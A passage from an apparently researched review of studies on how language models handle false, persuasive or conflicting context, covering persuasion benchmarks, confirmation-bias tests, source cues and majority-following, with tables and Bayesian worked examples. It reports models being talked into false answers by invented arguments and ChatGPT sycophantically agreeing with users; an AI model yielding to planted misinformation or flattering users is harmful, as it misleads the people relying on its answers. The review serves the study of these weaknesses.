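| Vicuna 7B | 75.3 / 65.1 | 73.9 / 58.3 | 64.8 / 55.8 | 57.4 / 47.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.4 / 88.3 | 85.0 / 85.5 | 80.7 / 83.3 | 81.5 / 79.2 |

Across all of Farm, logical appeals produced the highest misinformed rate in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and credibility appeals did so in the other five. Emotional appeals were weaker, and ChatGPT resisted them slightly better than it resisted plain repetition. It was also easier to persuade most models to drop a correct answer than to adopt a specific wrong one, with about a threefold difference for GPT-4.

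A logical appeal here is a text that offers reasons. The argument need not be sound, because GPT-4 was allowed to invent facts. The messages averaged more than 200 words, so part of their advantage over a repeated sentence may come from length. Length is less likely to explain the gap between logical and emotional appeals, since both were full passages. The credibility messages claim authority and also give reasons, as the supposed scholar of ancient languages blames the error on a linguistic anomaly.

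In a conversation, unlike a document, the false claim comes from the user, so sycophancy can play a part. Xu and colleagues saw ChatGPT agree with the user in its reply but still give the right answer in the separate check. This happened in roughly a quarter to nearly half of the conversations, depending on the question set, so counting only the replies would have overstated how often its answers changed. The model's replies also stay in the history, so an early concession becomes part of its input at the next turn. Because the test stops at the first wrong answer, the misinformed rate can only rise with more turns, and an occasional random error counts as persuasion.

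These pressures don't necessarily give a conversation more influence than a document. In a side experiment on yes-or-no questions, the researchers put several copies of the false statement into a single prompt, told ChatGPT to "learn the following" and then immediately asked the question. ChatGPT gave the false answer much more often than it did after ten turns of repeated assertion.

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) rebuilt the test for six later models and varied the messages. In one variation, a note gave the speaker a supervisory role. In others, GPT-4o rewrote the messages to be more polite or to include statistics. The table gives their robustness scores for general-knowledge questions. Each score is 100 minus the percentage misinformed by the fourth turn, averaged over the types of appeal.

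| Model | Original messages | Authority | Polite | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0 | 82.5 | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 31.6 | 42.4 | 43.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 27.4 | 21.7 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 | 5.0 | 23.5 | 19.0 |

A claim of authority made Llama 3.3 70B clearly easier to persuade, and GPT-4o mini and the Qwen models easier to persuade by a smaller amount. It tripled the score of Mistral 7B. Polite wording and statistics made the two least resistant models harder to persuade. A human check of a sample found some off-topic emotional appeals and statistics that contradicted one another, so the rewriting may have weakened the arguments as well as changed their tone.

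The subject of the questions had a more consistent effect than the wording. With the original messages, the average score was 18.0% on medical questions and 43.5% on general knowledge. Adding statistics lowered GPT-4o mini's medical score from 42.9% to 28.2%. Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, but the six tested models, none of which was a frontier model, may have been less sure of the medical ones.

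Both tests use only false messages. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) also measures whether models accept valid corrections.

### Arguments on contested issues

A model that changes its answer from Jonah to Noah makes a mistake, but it may be reasonable for a model to follow a good argument about whether schools should require uniforms. For *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) collected 107 debatable issues like this one from ProCon, a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica, with 517 human-written arguments for one side and 498 for the other.

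They object that ConflictingQA's questions may push a model towards one answer, so for their own benchmark they had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn each issue into a neutral choice. For example, "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" became a choice between the positions that such a diet is beneficial and that it is not. The objection matters for how often a model answers Yes overall, but less for the effects of Wan and colleagues' edits, because the question's wording stayed the same before and after each edit.

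Each model chose a position with no arguments in the prompt, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, and with equal numbers for both sides. Five models answered on all 107 issues. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini answered on the ten issues on which those five had disagreed most.

The models generally moved towards the arguments they read. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when given only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B took a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, in every run with only negative arguments, but in just 6.7% of runs when the prompt also included one positive argument. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved the answers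 by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

Other positions hardly changed. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before reading any arguments, and every model tested on the full set had issues on which one-sided arguments made no difference. Arguments occasionally backfired, as when Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2% more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against it.

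Triedman and Shmatikov's overall open-mindedness score runs from 0 to 100, and the nine models scored between about 5 and 11. The scale exaggerates how strongly they resisted the arguments. A model earns points only when its most common answer flips from the position it took without arguments. Each one-sided set of arguments has a weight of 1, each three-to-one set has a weight of 2, and the balanced sets have a weight of 3, out of a total of 9. A model that reversed completely whenever most of the arguments opposed it, and otherwise kept its position, would score (1 + 2)/9, or 33 out of 100.

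The benchmark varies the number of arguments and which side they take, but not how well they are written or in what style. The researchers conclude that an authoritative source can easily sway a model, but all their arguments came from the same reputable website, so they had no comparison with a less reputable source. The experiment therefore shows that 2025 models respond strongly to the content of arguments, but not how much the source's authority added.

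### The wording of a single claim

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of false claims in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They took 3,462 facts from PopQA, gave each a false alternative and expressed the alternative in 19 ways, with ten templates for each. The false claim that London is the capital of France could appear as a plain statement, a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), a rumour, a brother's belief or a remark to a small child. They tested open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

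After each expression, the model answered two questions, whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. It counted as following the claim only if it said No to Paris and Yes to London, so that a general preference for Yes or No would not count. The analysis covered only facts the model had got right in both forms unaided, so every false claim it adopted replaced a correct answer. The context-following rate is one minus the memorization ratio.

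The researchers ranked the 19 expressions for each of 16 models and tested whether each expression's average rank differed from chance. Six ranked significantly higher than chance: speech directed at a child, commands, formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Four ranked significantly lower: counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, weak certainty ("might be") and questions. The other nine, including strong certainty ("definitely"), hearsay, social media style and sarcasm, did not differ significantly from chance.

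Some of this behavior is reasonable. "My brother believes" is weaker support than a reference book, and "might be" invites doubt. After "Suppose London is the capital of France", a model may be right to answer that London is the capital, since it can answer within the hypothetical without adopting the claim as fact. The models' response to sarcasm is harder to justify. Most people would read "Oh sure, everyone knows London is the capital of France" as a denial, but the experiment found no reliable sign that models did.

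A rank also doesn't show how large a difference is. An expression that raised adoption by one point in every model could rank higher than one that raised it by ten points in half of them. The larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often, and in several families the gaps between groups of expressions grew with model size, possibly because the smallest models followed nearly everything. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model with instruction tuning (training on requests and suitable responses) followed almost every false claim, so wording could make little difference.

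### Dates, sources and page design

In *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, Chiang and Lee (2024) tested source cues other than attribution within a sentence. They gave models a yes-or-no question with two web pages that supported opposite answers, then swapped details between the pages while leaving the arguments in place. Apart from ordinary variation between runs, any change in the answer must therefore come from the swapped detail.

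Swapping the publication dates could change the answer for most models, but swapping the sources had little effect. The pages' visual appearance strongly affected Claude 3's answers. Preferring a newer page makes sense when the facts may have changed, but a false page can have today's date, and good design is even weaker evidence that a page is true. Other researchers have found that models do prefer some types of source, although repetition can reverse this preference.

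Omar and colleagues (2026), writing in *The Lancet Digital Health*, gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims in different registers, meaning the kinds of language used in particular settings. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, the claims appeared in social media dialogues, in real hospital discharge notes to which the team had added one false recommendation, and in 300 simulated cases checked by physicians. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that the discharge notes misled the models more often than the social media dialogues did.

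Reuters attributed this to the apparent authority of the source, which is plausible, but the two kinds of text also differ in other ways. The researchers themselves wrote the false recommendations in the notes, whereas the social media claims were already in circulation, and a model's training data may have included rebuttals of them. Each discharge note also contains only one error among accurate clinical details. Isolating the effect of register would require testing the same false claim in both a note and a post.

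In another part of the study, the researchers kept each claim the same but presented it once neutrally and once with each of ten fallacies, such as circular reasoning. Most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that only appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments, which warn that one step will lead to disaster, made acceptance more likely. Appeals to popularity lowered acceptance the most, by almost 20 percentage points according to Dennstädt in *Medical False Statements*. Perhaps models have learned to associate "everyone says so" with unreliable claims.

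*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, compares existing harmful health documents with false ones generated from scratch to mislead. Across six models, the generated documents consistently reduced accuracy more and could bring it close to zero. A generated document can address the exact question and support one answer throughout, while a real web page often includes irrelevant material or qualifies its claims. This fits the finding in ConflictingQA that relevance and direct support matter, although the thesis doesn't separate those properties from style.

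### Why style matters in some experiments and not in others

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the experiments compare different things. Every paragraph in ConflictingQA already gave reasons for its answer, and the edits only added references or a more confident tone. Farm compared a bare assertion with a page of argument. The large effect in Farm came mostly from the reasons, since emotional appeals had much less effect. Sun and colleagues similarly found that models were less likely to ignore a passage that explained why the stored answer was wrong than one that simply contradicted it.

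The effect of a source cue probably depends on the surrounding text too. When a prompt contains only "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London", the attribution is the only support the prompt gives for the claim. On a full web page, the publisher's name is a small part of several hundred words of content, which may be why exchanging sources had so little effect in Chiang and Lee's experiment. No study has yet tested this by putting the same attribution on a bare sentence and on a full page.

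The instructions also differed. Wan and colleagues told models to use only the supplied text, which gave them little reason to check a well-referenced paragraph against their stored knowledge. Xu and colleagues asked about facts that the model had just answered correctly, so persuasion had to override a stored answer rather than just outweigh another paragraph, as in ConflictingQA.

The more certain a model already is for or against an answer, the less a cue can change how often it gives that answer. Suppose that a formal tone adds 1 to the log-odds of a passage's answer, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio between that answer's probability and the alternative's. If the model would otherwise have given the passage's answer 50% of the time, it now gives it 73% of the time. The same increase in log-odds raises a rate of 98% only to about 99%, and a rate of 2% only to about 5%. A cue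 of constant strength can therefore look important in one experiment and negligible in another. Most models in Jeripity Venkata's test with bare false sentences were already close to the upper limit.

Starting points don't explain all the differences between models, however. In the Farm conversations that denied the correct answer, replacing repetition with logical appeals multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by more than six for GPT-4 but by only about 1.4 for Llama 2, even though GPT-4 resisted repetition much better. A more capable model may be better at connecting a reason to the question, which is useful when the reason is true but also makes the model easier to mislead with a made-up one.

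Finally, the studies measure different outcomes. A win rate measures how often a model chooses one of two answers, and Du and colleagues' ranks can show small differences that recur across models. Wan and colleagues mention research by Aggarwal and colleagues that instead measures how much of a page's text ends up in a long answer. According to Triedman and Shmatikov, that research found that rewriting pages to include statistics and quotations was highly effective at making them more prominent in AI search results. A page can gain space in an answer without changing the answer's conclusion, so style may help get a false passage quoted even where it doesn't help get it adopted.

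## Confirmation bias when supporting and contradicting passages appear together

A search usually returns several documents, and some may support a model's stored answer while others contradict it. In 2023, Xie and colleagues tested the simplest case, with one passage on each side. Models that had mostly abandoned their stored answers when shown only a contradicting passage kept them about half the time or more when also shown a supporting one.

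The researchers called this a strong confirmation bias, a term from psychology for people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. A language model with this bias would give evidence that agrees with its stored knowledge more weight than equally good evidence against it. The experiment doesn't establish such a bias, because an unbiased model could also return to its stored answer when a second passage supports it.

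### One passage on each side

Each model read, in random order, the paragraph it had written earlier to support its stored answer and the contradicting passage written by ChatGPT. It could again answer "Uncertain". The table gives the memorization ratios.

| Model | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.4% | 72.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58.4% | 84.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 56.8% | 55.3% |
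| Qwen 7B | 52.3% | 56.8% |
| Vicuna 33B | 51.7% | 53.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 45.9% | 87.0% |
| ChatGPT | 43.0% | 50.0% |

On PopQA, no model's ratio exceeded 15.8% when it saw only contradicting passages, so adding a supporting passage made a large difference. But calling the bias "strong" fits GPT-4 better than Qwen 7B or Vicuna 33B, which split almost evenly between the two answers. ChatGPT and Vicuna 7B chose the contradicting answer more often than their own.

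The two highest ratios come from small models on StrategyQA, where every answer is true or false. On that dataset, Vicuna 7B kept its stored answer 44.9% of the time even when it read two contradicting passages and no supporting one. A model that ignores the evidence and leans towards "true" will often give the same answer with and without documents, which would raise its memorization ratio.

GPT-4's ratio on PopQA rose to about 80% for the most popular subjects, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. Xie and colleagues suggest that models form firmer beliefs about subjects that appeared more often in their training data. This is plausible, but an unbiased reader would also keep its answer more often for famous subjects, because its stored answer is more likely to be right and a false passage is easier to recognise as false.

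### The effect of order

The researchers then fixed the order of the two passages for four of the models. The table gives the memorization ratios when each passage comes first.

| Model | PopQA: supporting first | PopQA: contradicting first | StrategyQA: supporting first | StrategyQA: contradicting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 40.1% | 59.5% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.7% | 73.6% | 70.5% |
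| PaLM 2 | 38.6% | 72.2% | 43.6% | 76.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.3% | 82.8% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

Llama 2 7B went from 33.3% to 82.8% on PopQA when the same two passages changed places. It and PaLM 2 favoured whichever passage came later, while ChatGPT favoured the earlier one. GPT-4 hardly changed. (Its ratio with random order was 61.9% in this test, slightly below the 65.4% in the main results.)

Log-odds can roughly separate the effect of order from the preference for the stored answer. The midpoint between a model's two PopQA results estimates the preference, because the order effects cancel there. The distance from the midpoint to either result estimates the effect of order. The two models favoured their stored answers about equally, at 0.44 for Llama 2 7B and 0.48 for GPT-4, but the order effect was 1.13 for Llama 2 7B and 0.04 for GPT-4. For Llama 2 7B, a passage's position therefore mattered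 more than twice as much as whether it agreed with the stored answer.

Sensitivity to order isn't a fixed property of a model either. Llama 2 7B's ratio changed by only 2.2 percentage points on StrategyQA.

### What an unbiased reader would answer

For a reader following Bayes' rule, two independent passages change the log-odds of the stored answer by simple addition and subtraction:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + strength of supporting passage − strength of contradicting passage.

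The prior log-odds express the reader's preference before it reads either passage, and a passage's strength is how far it shifts the log-odds towards the answer it supports. If the supporting and contradicting passages are equally strong, they cancel, and a Bayesian reader is left with its prior, which favors the stored answer. If it always chose the more probable answer, it would give the stored one every time, for a memorization ratio of 100%. If it instead chose at random in proportion to its probabilities, the ratio would equal its average confidence in the stored answer, which might be 65% or 90%. In either case, we should expect an even split only if the reader had no preference at the start.

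So a ratio above 50% is not in itself evidence of bias. If the passages were equally strong, it would be more puzzling that GPT-4 switched from its stored answer in about a third of cases. Differences in strength between the two passages on individual questions, order effects and random variation could each explain some of these changes.

The "Uncertain" option complicates the comparison because a cautious reader might choose it after seeing two equally convincing passages, but the models rarely did. In a related PopQA test that added one irrelevant passage to the pair, ChatGPT chose "Uncertain" 2.7% of the time and Llama 2 7B 0.3%.

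An invented example shows why a reader can adopt a lone passage and then return to its stored answer without being inconsistent. Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident in its stored answer, and each passage multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by five. The table gives the final probability of the stored answer for four kinds of reader.

| Reader | Contradicting passage alone | One passage on each side |
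|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 44% | 80% |
| Keeps only a quarter of its prior log-odds | 22% | 59% |
| Counts supporting evidence double | 44% | 95% |
| Counts contradicting evidence half | 64% | 90% |

The first three readers all adopt the contradicting passage's answer when they see it alone, and return to their own answer when a supporting passage is added. Only the third has a confirmation bias. The second gives its stored knowledge too little influence (a prior weight of 0.25, compared with one for a Bayesian reader), but it still returns to its own answer because even a weak preference decides the answer when the two passages cancel each other out.

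The fourth reader also has a confirmation bias, but it keeps its stored answer even when the contradicting passage appears alone. Most of the models in the 2023 experiment didn't do that when the contradicting passage was well written. So if they have a confirmation bias, it must be narrower than a general reluctance to accept contradicting evidence. They might overweight supporting evidence, or discount contradicting evidence only when they also see an alternative.

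To show confirmation bias, an experiment would have to find that a model gives unequal weight to equally good passages. It could give the same pair of passages to two models with opposite stored answers and measure each model's log-odds before and after reading. If both models were Bayesian and assigned the same evidential weight to any given passage, their log-odds would shift by the same amount in the same direction. Confirmation bias would move the log-odds further apart, and too little weight on prior knowledge would bring them closer together. Because these two errors could offset each other, the experiment would also need to test each passage alone. The 2023 results don't allow this comparison because each model read its own supporting passage.

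### Whether the passages were equally good

Every model in the 2023 experiment except ChatGPT read a supporting passage it had written itself and a contradicting passage written by ChatGPT. A preference for their own writing could therefore look like a preference for their stored answers. ChatGPT wrote both of its passages and showed no preference for its stored answer on either question set. This fits the authorship explanation, but one model is weak evidence, and Vicuna 7B also fell below 50% on PopQA despite reading its own supporting passages.

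Filtering the questions may also have given the supporting passages an advantage. The researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own supporting paragraph, so the model had already kept its answer after reading each supporting passage that remained. For the contradicting passages, a separate model checked only that they supported their answers.

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) suggests that a passage's authorship can greatly affect whether a model relies on it. For each question, the researchers paired a Wikipedia passage found by a search system with a passage written by a language model, in random order. They kept pairs in which only one passage led the tested model to the right answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 91.3% of questions correctly when only the model-written passage led to the right answer, and 17.7% when only the Wikipedia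 passage did. It had answered all the questions in the second group correctly when given the Wikipedia passage alone.

This preference could have been confirmation bias, because a model's own passages tend to agree with its stored knowledge. The researchers therefore selected questions on which the model's unaided answer differed from the answers in both passages. GPT-3.5 still gave the answer from its own passage 67.8% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the Wikipedia passage and 0.9% for its unaided answer. The selection doesn't entirely remove the influence of stored knowledge, since a model may write about an answer to which it assigns nearly as much probability as its first choice. But the preference was almost as strong when Llama 2 13B wrote the generated passages, with GPT-3.5 giving their answer 67.2% of the time and the Wikipedia answer 15.3%.

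Much of the advantage seems to come from how the passages present the answer. Written passages shared more wording with the question than retrieved ones did, and models tended to prefer them more strongly as this difference grew. They were also complete, whereas search systems often cut pages into fixed-length pieces. When the researchers cut longer written passages to the same length, ending at a full sentence, the preference weakened. For Llama 2 13B on Natural Questions, it fell from 0.61 to 0.26 on a scale where zero means no preference and one means always following the written passage.

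Both passages in the 2023 experiment came from language models, so only a model's additional preference for its own writing is relevant there, and that preference was smaller. Llama 2 13B followed the model-written passage 69.9% of the time when it had written the passage itself and 62.4% when GPT-3.5 had. For GPT-3.5, the difference was less than one percentage point. These figures come from different sets of questions, but an effect of this size could more easily explain Qwen 7B's 52.3% in the 2023 results than GPT-4's 65.4%.

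In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) altered facts from Wikidata, an open database, to create conflicting claims. Llama 3 70B then wrote passages for both the original and altered claims in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news report. The researchers tested twelve models from the Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 families on multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly both unaided and with a supporting passage.

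All twelve models had memorization ratios below 50% with only a contradicting passage and above 50% with one supporting and one contradicting passage. The return to stored answers therefore doesn't depend on a model having written the supporting passage. It still doesn't show that the models weighted the passages unequally, since by Bayes' rule it could also occur with equal weighting. The passages may also have differed in plausibility, because each supporting passage described a real fact while the contradicting one had to make an altered claim convincing.

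Some of the apparent conflicts also arose because the question lacked detail. Besides plain misinformation, Su and colleagues used passages about the situation in a future year and passages about a different person or thing with the same name. If the question gives no date or description, the stored answer is reasonable. When the researchers added the relevant year or description, Llama 3 70B's memorization ratio fell from 67.5% to 8.3%. Evidently, the model could still use the contradicting passage alongside a supporting one when the question made clear which applied.

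Order mattered here too, and the larger models tended to favour the later passage. When the contradicting passage was closest to the question, the ratio was 56.4% for Llama 2 7B and 39.0% for Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B would therefore have seemed to prefer its stored answers or to reject them, depending on the order of the passages.

### Real documents and newer models

*HealthContradict* (December 2025) uses real web pages rather than specially written passages. It contains 920 pairs of pages on 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help with weight loss. The pages average 2,347 words. Experts judged which answer each page supported, and scientific evidence determined which answer was correct. Each model answered the questions with no pages, with one page, and with both pages in each order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the eight models.

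| Model | Unaided | Correct page only | Incorrect page only | Both: correct first | Both: incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

These are accuracy rates, not memorization ratios, but they can still show whether two opposing pages cancel out and leave the model with its stored answer. If that always happened, accuracy with both pages would equal unaided accuracy. GPT-4o did better than that in both orders, so it must have replaced some wrong stored answers. Llama 3.1 8B did much worse, changing a right answer to a wrong one in 24.1% of cases with the correct page first and 27.8% with the incorrect page first.

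Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further medical training, stayed within three points of its unaided accuracy. It may have returned to its stored answers, but accuracy would also have stayed about the same if as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Llama 3.1 8B's results with single pages show that a preference for one answer can look like a preference for stored knowledge. The model kept 66.5% of its wrong answers after reading a correct page, but changed 58.7% of its right answers after reading an incorrect one. A preference for "Yes" could produce both figures, because the correct answer was "No" for 73.5% of the pairs. The model's accuracy also fell when it read only the correct page, which is hard to attribute to confirmation bias.

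Correct pages may have had better arguments or sources than the pages opposing them. Models were also prompted to answer from the pages, which discourages the use of stored knowledge. The 920 pairs come from only 81 questions, so each unaided answer counts about eleven times on average, and a few unusual questions could noticeably affect the comparison.

GPT-4o was 13.4 points more accurate when the correct page came first, unlike the Llama 2 models that had favoured later passages. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, also report that models consistently favoured earlier evidence, a tendency they measured mainly in summaries. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 5,781 sets of conflicting passages.

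Their measure estimates how much each passage raises the probability of the summary a model wrote. In summaries about different people or things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69.0% of this influence for Llama 3.1 8B. These questions had about three passages each, so an even share would be roughly a third. The summaries don't involve a conflict between a stored answer and another one, so they provide evidence about order but not about confirmation bias.

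### Advice for and against a first answer

A study from Google DeepMind and University College London comes closer to testing for confirmation bias, and it found the opposite. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and recorded the probability each model gave to its choice. A second prompt then reported another language model's answer and its accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers had invented this other model, so they could make it agree or disagree while keeping its stated accuracy the same.

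Suppose a model is 80% confident in its first answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Bayes' rule lowers the odds that the answer is correct from 4 to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7, which is a probability of 63%. If the adviser agrees, the odds rise to 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3, which is a probability of 90%. The researchers used these exact Bayesian changes as a benchmark for the model's actual changes in confidence.

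On average, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have after opposing advice and 1.095 times as much after supporting advice. At the first rate, the model's confidence in the example would fall from 80% to about 37%, enough to reverse an answer that a Bayesian reader would keep. GPT-4o also overweighted opposing advice.

The confidence levels at which Gemma switched answers show the same thing. With two options, a Bayesian reader should switch only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy, so the thresholds for advisers with 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy should be 50%, 60% and 70%. Gemma still switched about half the time at confidence levels of 77%, 92% and 96%, respectively. An adviser with 50% accuracy does no better than chance, so its advice should have had no effect.

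In these tests, Gemma couldn't see its first answer. When the researchers left that answer visible in the conversation, the share of answers it changed after opposing advice fell from 85.0% to 39.2%. They call this a choice-supportive bias, meaning extra confidence in an option because one has already chosen it. The effect vanished when they attributed the visible answer to another model. After allowing for the extra confidence, they found that Gemma gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight, even with its own answer visible.

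Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models showed no confirmation bias under these conditions, and they leave open whether the models would under others. Unlike in a search result, the model never saw supporting and opposing advice together, and the advice consisted of an answer and an accuracy figure, with no argument. They also told the model that the adviser had trained on the same data. Agreement between two such models is weaker evidence than the Bayesian calculation assumes, so Gemma may have overweighted supporting advice more than the figure of 1.095 suggests.

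Even so, unlike the experiments with passages, this study controls the stated quality of the evidence on each side. Its results weaken the case that confirmation bias is a general tendency of language models. The choice-supportive bias doesn't readily explain the 2023 results either, because their prompt didn't present the supporting passage as the model's own earlier answer. That bias could contribute only if models recognised their own writing.

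### Why a model returns to its stored answer

The simplest explanation is that models resemble the second reader in the invented example, who has a weak prior. A single passage overrides that prior, but when two passages cancel out, the prior determines the answer. Such a model would seem too easily persuaded in the first case and stubborn in the second, even though it weighs evidence the same way in both.

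The supporting passage may also help partly by mentioning the stored answer. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) gave models real documents containing the right answers to questions the models had answered wrongly. Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer on only 0.4% to 3.4% of questions, depending on the question set. In many of the remaining errors, the wrong answer happened to appear in the document. One question asked for the main performer at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. The model's stored answer was Beyoncé, and the document named her as a guest and Coldplay as the headliner.

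The researchers then added the model's wrong answer from memory after each document, under the words "Unrelated text", and told the model to answer from the document. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Llama 2 7B kept 12.0% of its wrong answers, up from 0.4% without the added text. The added text gave no reason to believe the answer, so models can sometimes return to what they have stored without weighing evidence. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias and suggest it may explain the 2023 results.

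Mentioning the stored answer is probably only part of the explanation. A bare mention raised the share of stored answers to about 12%, while a full supporting passage raised Llama 2 7B's memorization ratio to 58.4% in the 2023 experiment. The studies used different questions and documents, so this comparison is only a rough guide. Adding a randomly chosen name as a control would show how much the effect depends on the name being the model's stored answer.

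The instructions may also matter. When a prompt contains one passage and asks for an answer based on the given information, only the passage's answer follows the instruction. With two opposing passages, either answer does, so the model can use its stored knowledge to choose between them. This would explain the change in behaviour even if the model had never judged the lone passage to be true. Jeripity Venkata's tests with single false sentences support the idea that instruction-following accounts for some adoption, because models followed the sentence much less often when told to use their own knowledge.

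An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing second passages that argue for the stored answer, mention it in passing or reject it. If a mention is enough, all three versions should make the model return to its stored answer more often. If the model is weighing evidence, only the version that argues for the answer should. If the instruction is responsible, the return should depend on whether the passage presents the stored answer as an acceptable reading of the supplied text.

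## Following the majority of passages

A language model follows the majority when it chooses the answer that more of the supplied passages support. Search results rarely divide evenly between two answers. Three pages may repeat a popular error while one corrects it, or one false page may appear among several accurate ones. Whether following the majority is sensible depends on how the passages came to agree.

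### When a majority is good evidence

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of three websites gives the right one 70% of the time. If the sites make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two of them are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

so the majority is more reliable than any one site. If each site is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than trusting a single site. Majority-following is therefore reasonable when the passages are independent and each is more often right than wrong. Independence here means that, given the true answer, one site's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Sites that copy from one another fail this condition.

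The accuracy condition is looser for questions with many possible answers. Sites that guess a film's director independently will rarely pick the same wrong name, so agreement on a name can be good evidence even when each site is usually wrong.

Sources also differ in accuracy, which determines how much each should shift a Bayesian reader's log-odds. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of several language models, gives this shift as ln(a / (1 − a)) for an independent source with accuracy a when there are two possible answers.

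If all the sources are equally accurate, the probability that the majority is right depends only on the margin between the two sides. With 70% accuracy and no prior preference, two sources against one give the majority's answer a probability of 70%, and so do eleven against ten. Twenty against ten give it more than 99.9%, although the majority's share of the sources is the same as with two against one. When accuracy varies, one good source can outweigh many poor ones. A source that is right 95% of the time outweighs seven that are right 60% of the time, but not eight.

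### Two passages against one

In 2023, Xie and colleagues gave models up to two supporting and two contradicting passages in random order. The table shows GPT-4's memorization ratios on PopQA and their log-odds.

| Supporting passages | Contradicting passages | Memorization ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.9% | −2.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 50.3% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 65.4% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2 | 75.4% | 1.12 |
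| 2 | 1 | 91.0% | 2.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 6.21 |

On both question sets, all eight models kept their stored answers more often when two passages supported the answer and one contradicted it than when one supported it and two contradicted it. GPT-4 did not always follow the majority, however, and kept half of its stored answers when the contradicting passages outnumbered the supporting one.

When GPT-4 had one passage on each side, adding a supporting passage raised its log-odds by 1.68, while adding a contradicting passage lowered them by 0.62. If the passages were equally good and GPT-4 weighted them equally, the two changes should be about the same size. The difference suggests that GPT-4 gave supporting passages more than twice as much weight as contradicting ones, as confirmation bias would predict.

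Other comparisons in the same data don't show this difference. When GPT-4 had one supporting and two contradicting passages, a second supporting passage raised its log-odds by 1.11. When it had two supporting and one contradicting, a second contradicting passage lowered them by 1.19. On StrategyQA, when GPT-4 started with one passage on each side, adding another to either side also changed the log-odds by nearly equal amounts, 1.08 and 1.14. However, GPT-4 answered "Uncertain" in 15% to 21% of those cases, and the log-odds exclude those answers. On PopQA, an extra contradicting passage had a larger effect than an extra supporting one for both PaLM 2 (1.95 against 0.57) and Llama 2 70B (1.63 against 0.65).

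Even GPT-4's lopsided result could come from a model that weights all passages equally, because each ratio pools thousands of questions. Suppose such a model always chooses the answer it finds more probable and, with one passage on each side, favours its stored answer strongly on some questions and weakly on others. An extra passage changes its answer only on the questions where it favours the stored answer weakly. The invented mix of questions below reproduces GPT-4's three figures exactly.

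| Reader's lean with one passage on each side | Share of questions | One on each side | Extra supporting passage | Extra contradicting passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards the stored answer | 50.3% | Stored | Stored | Stored |
| Weakly towards the stored answer | 15.1% | Stored | Stored | Passage |
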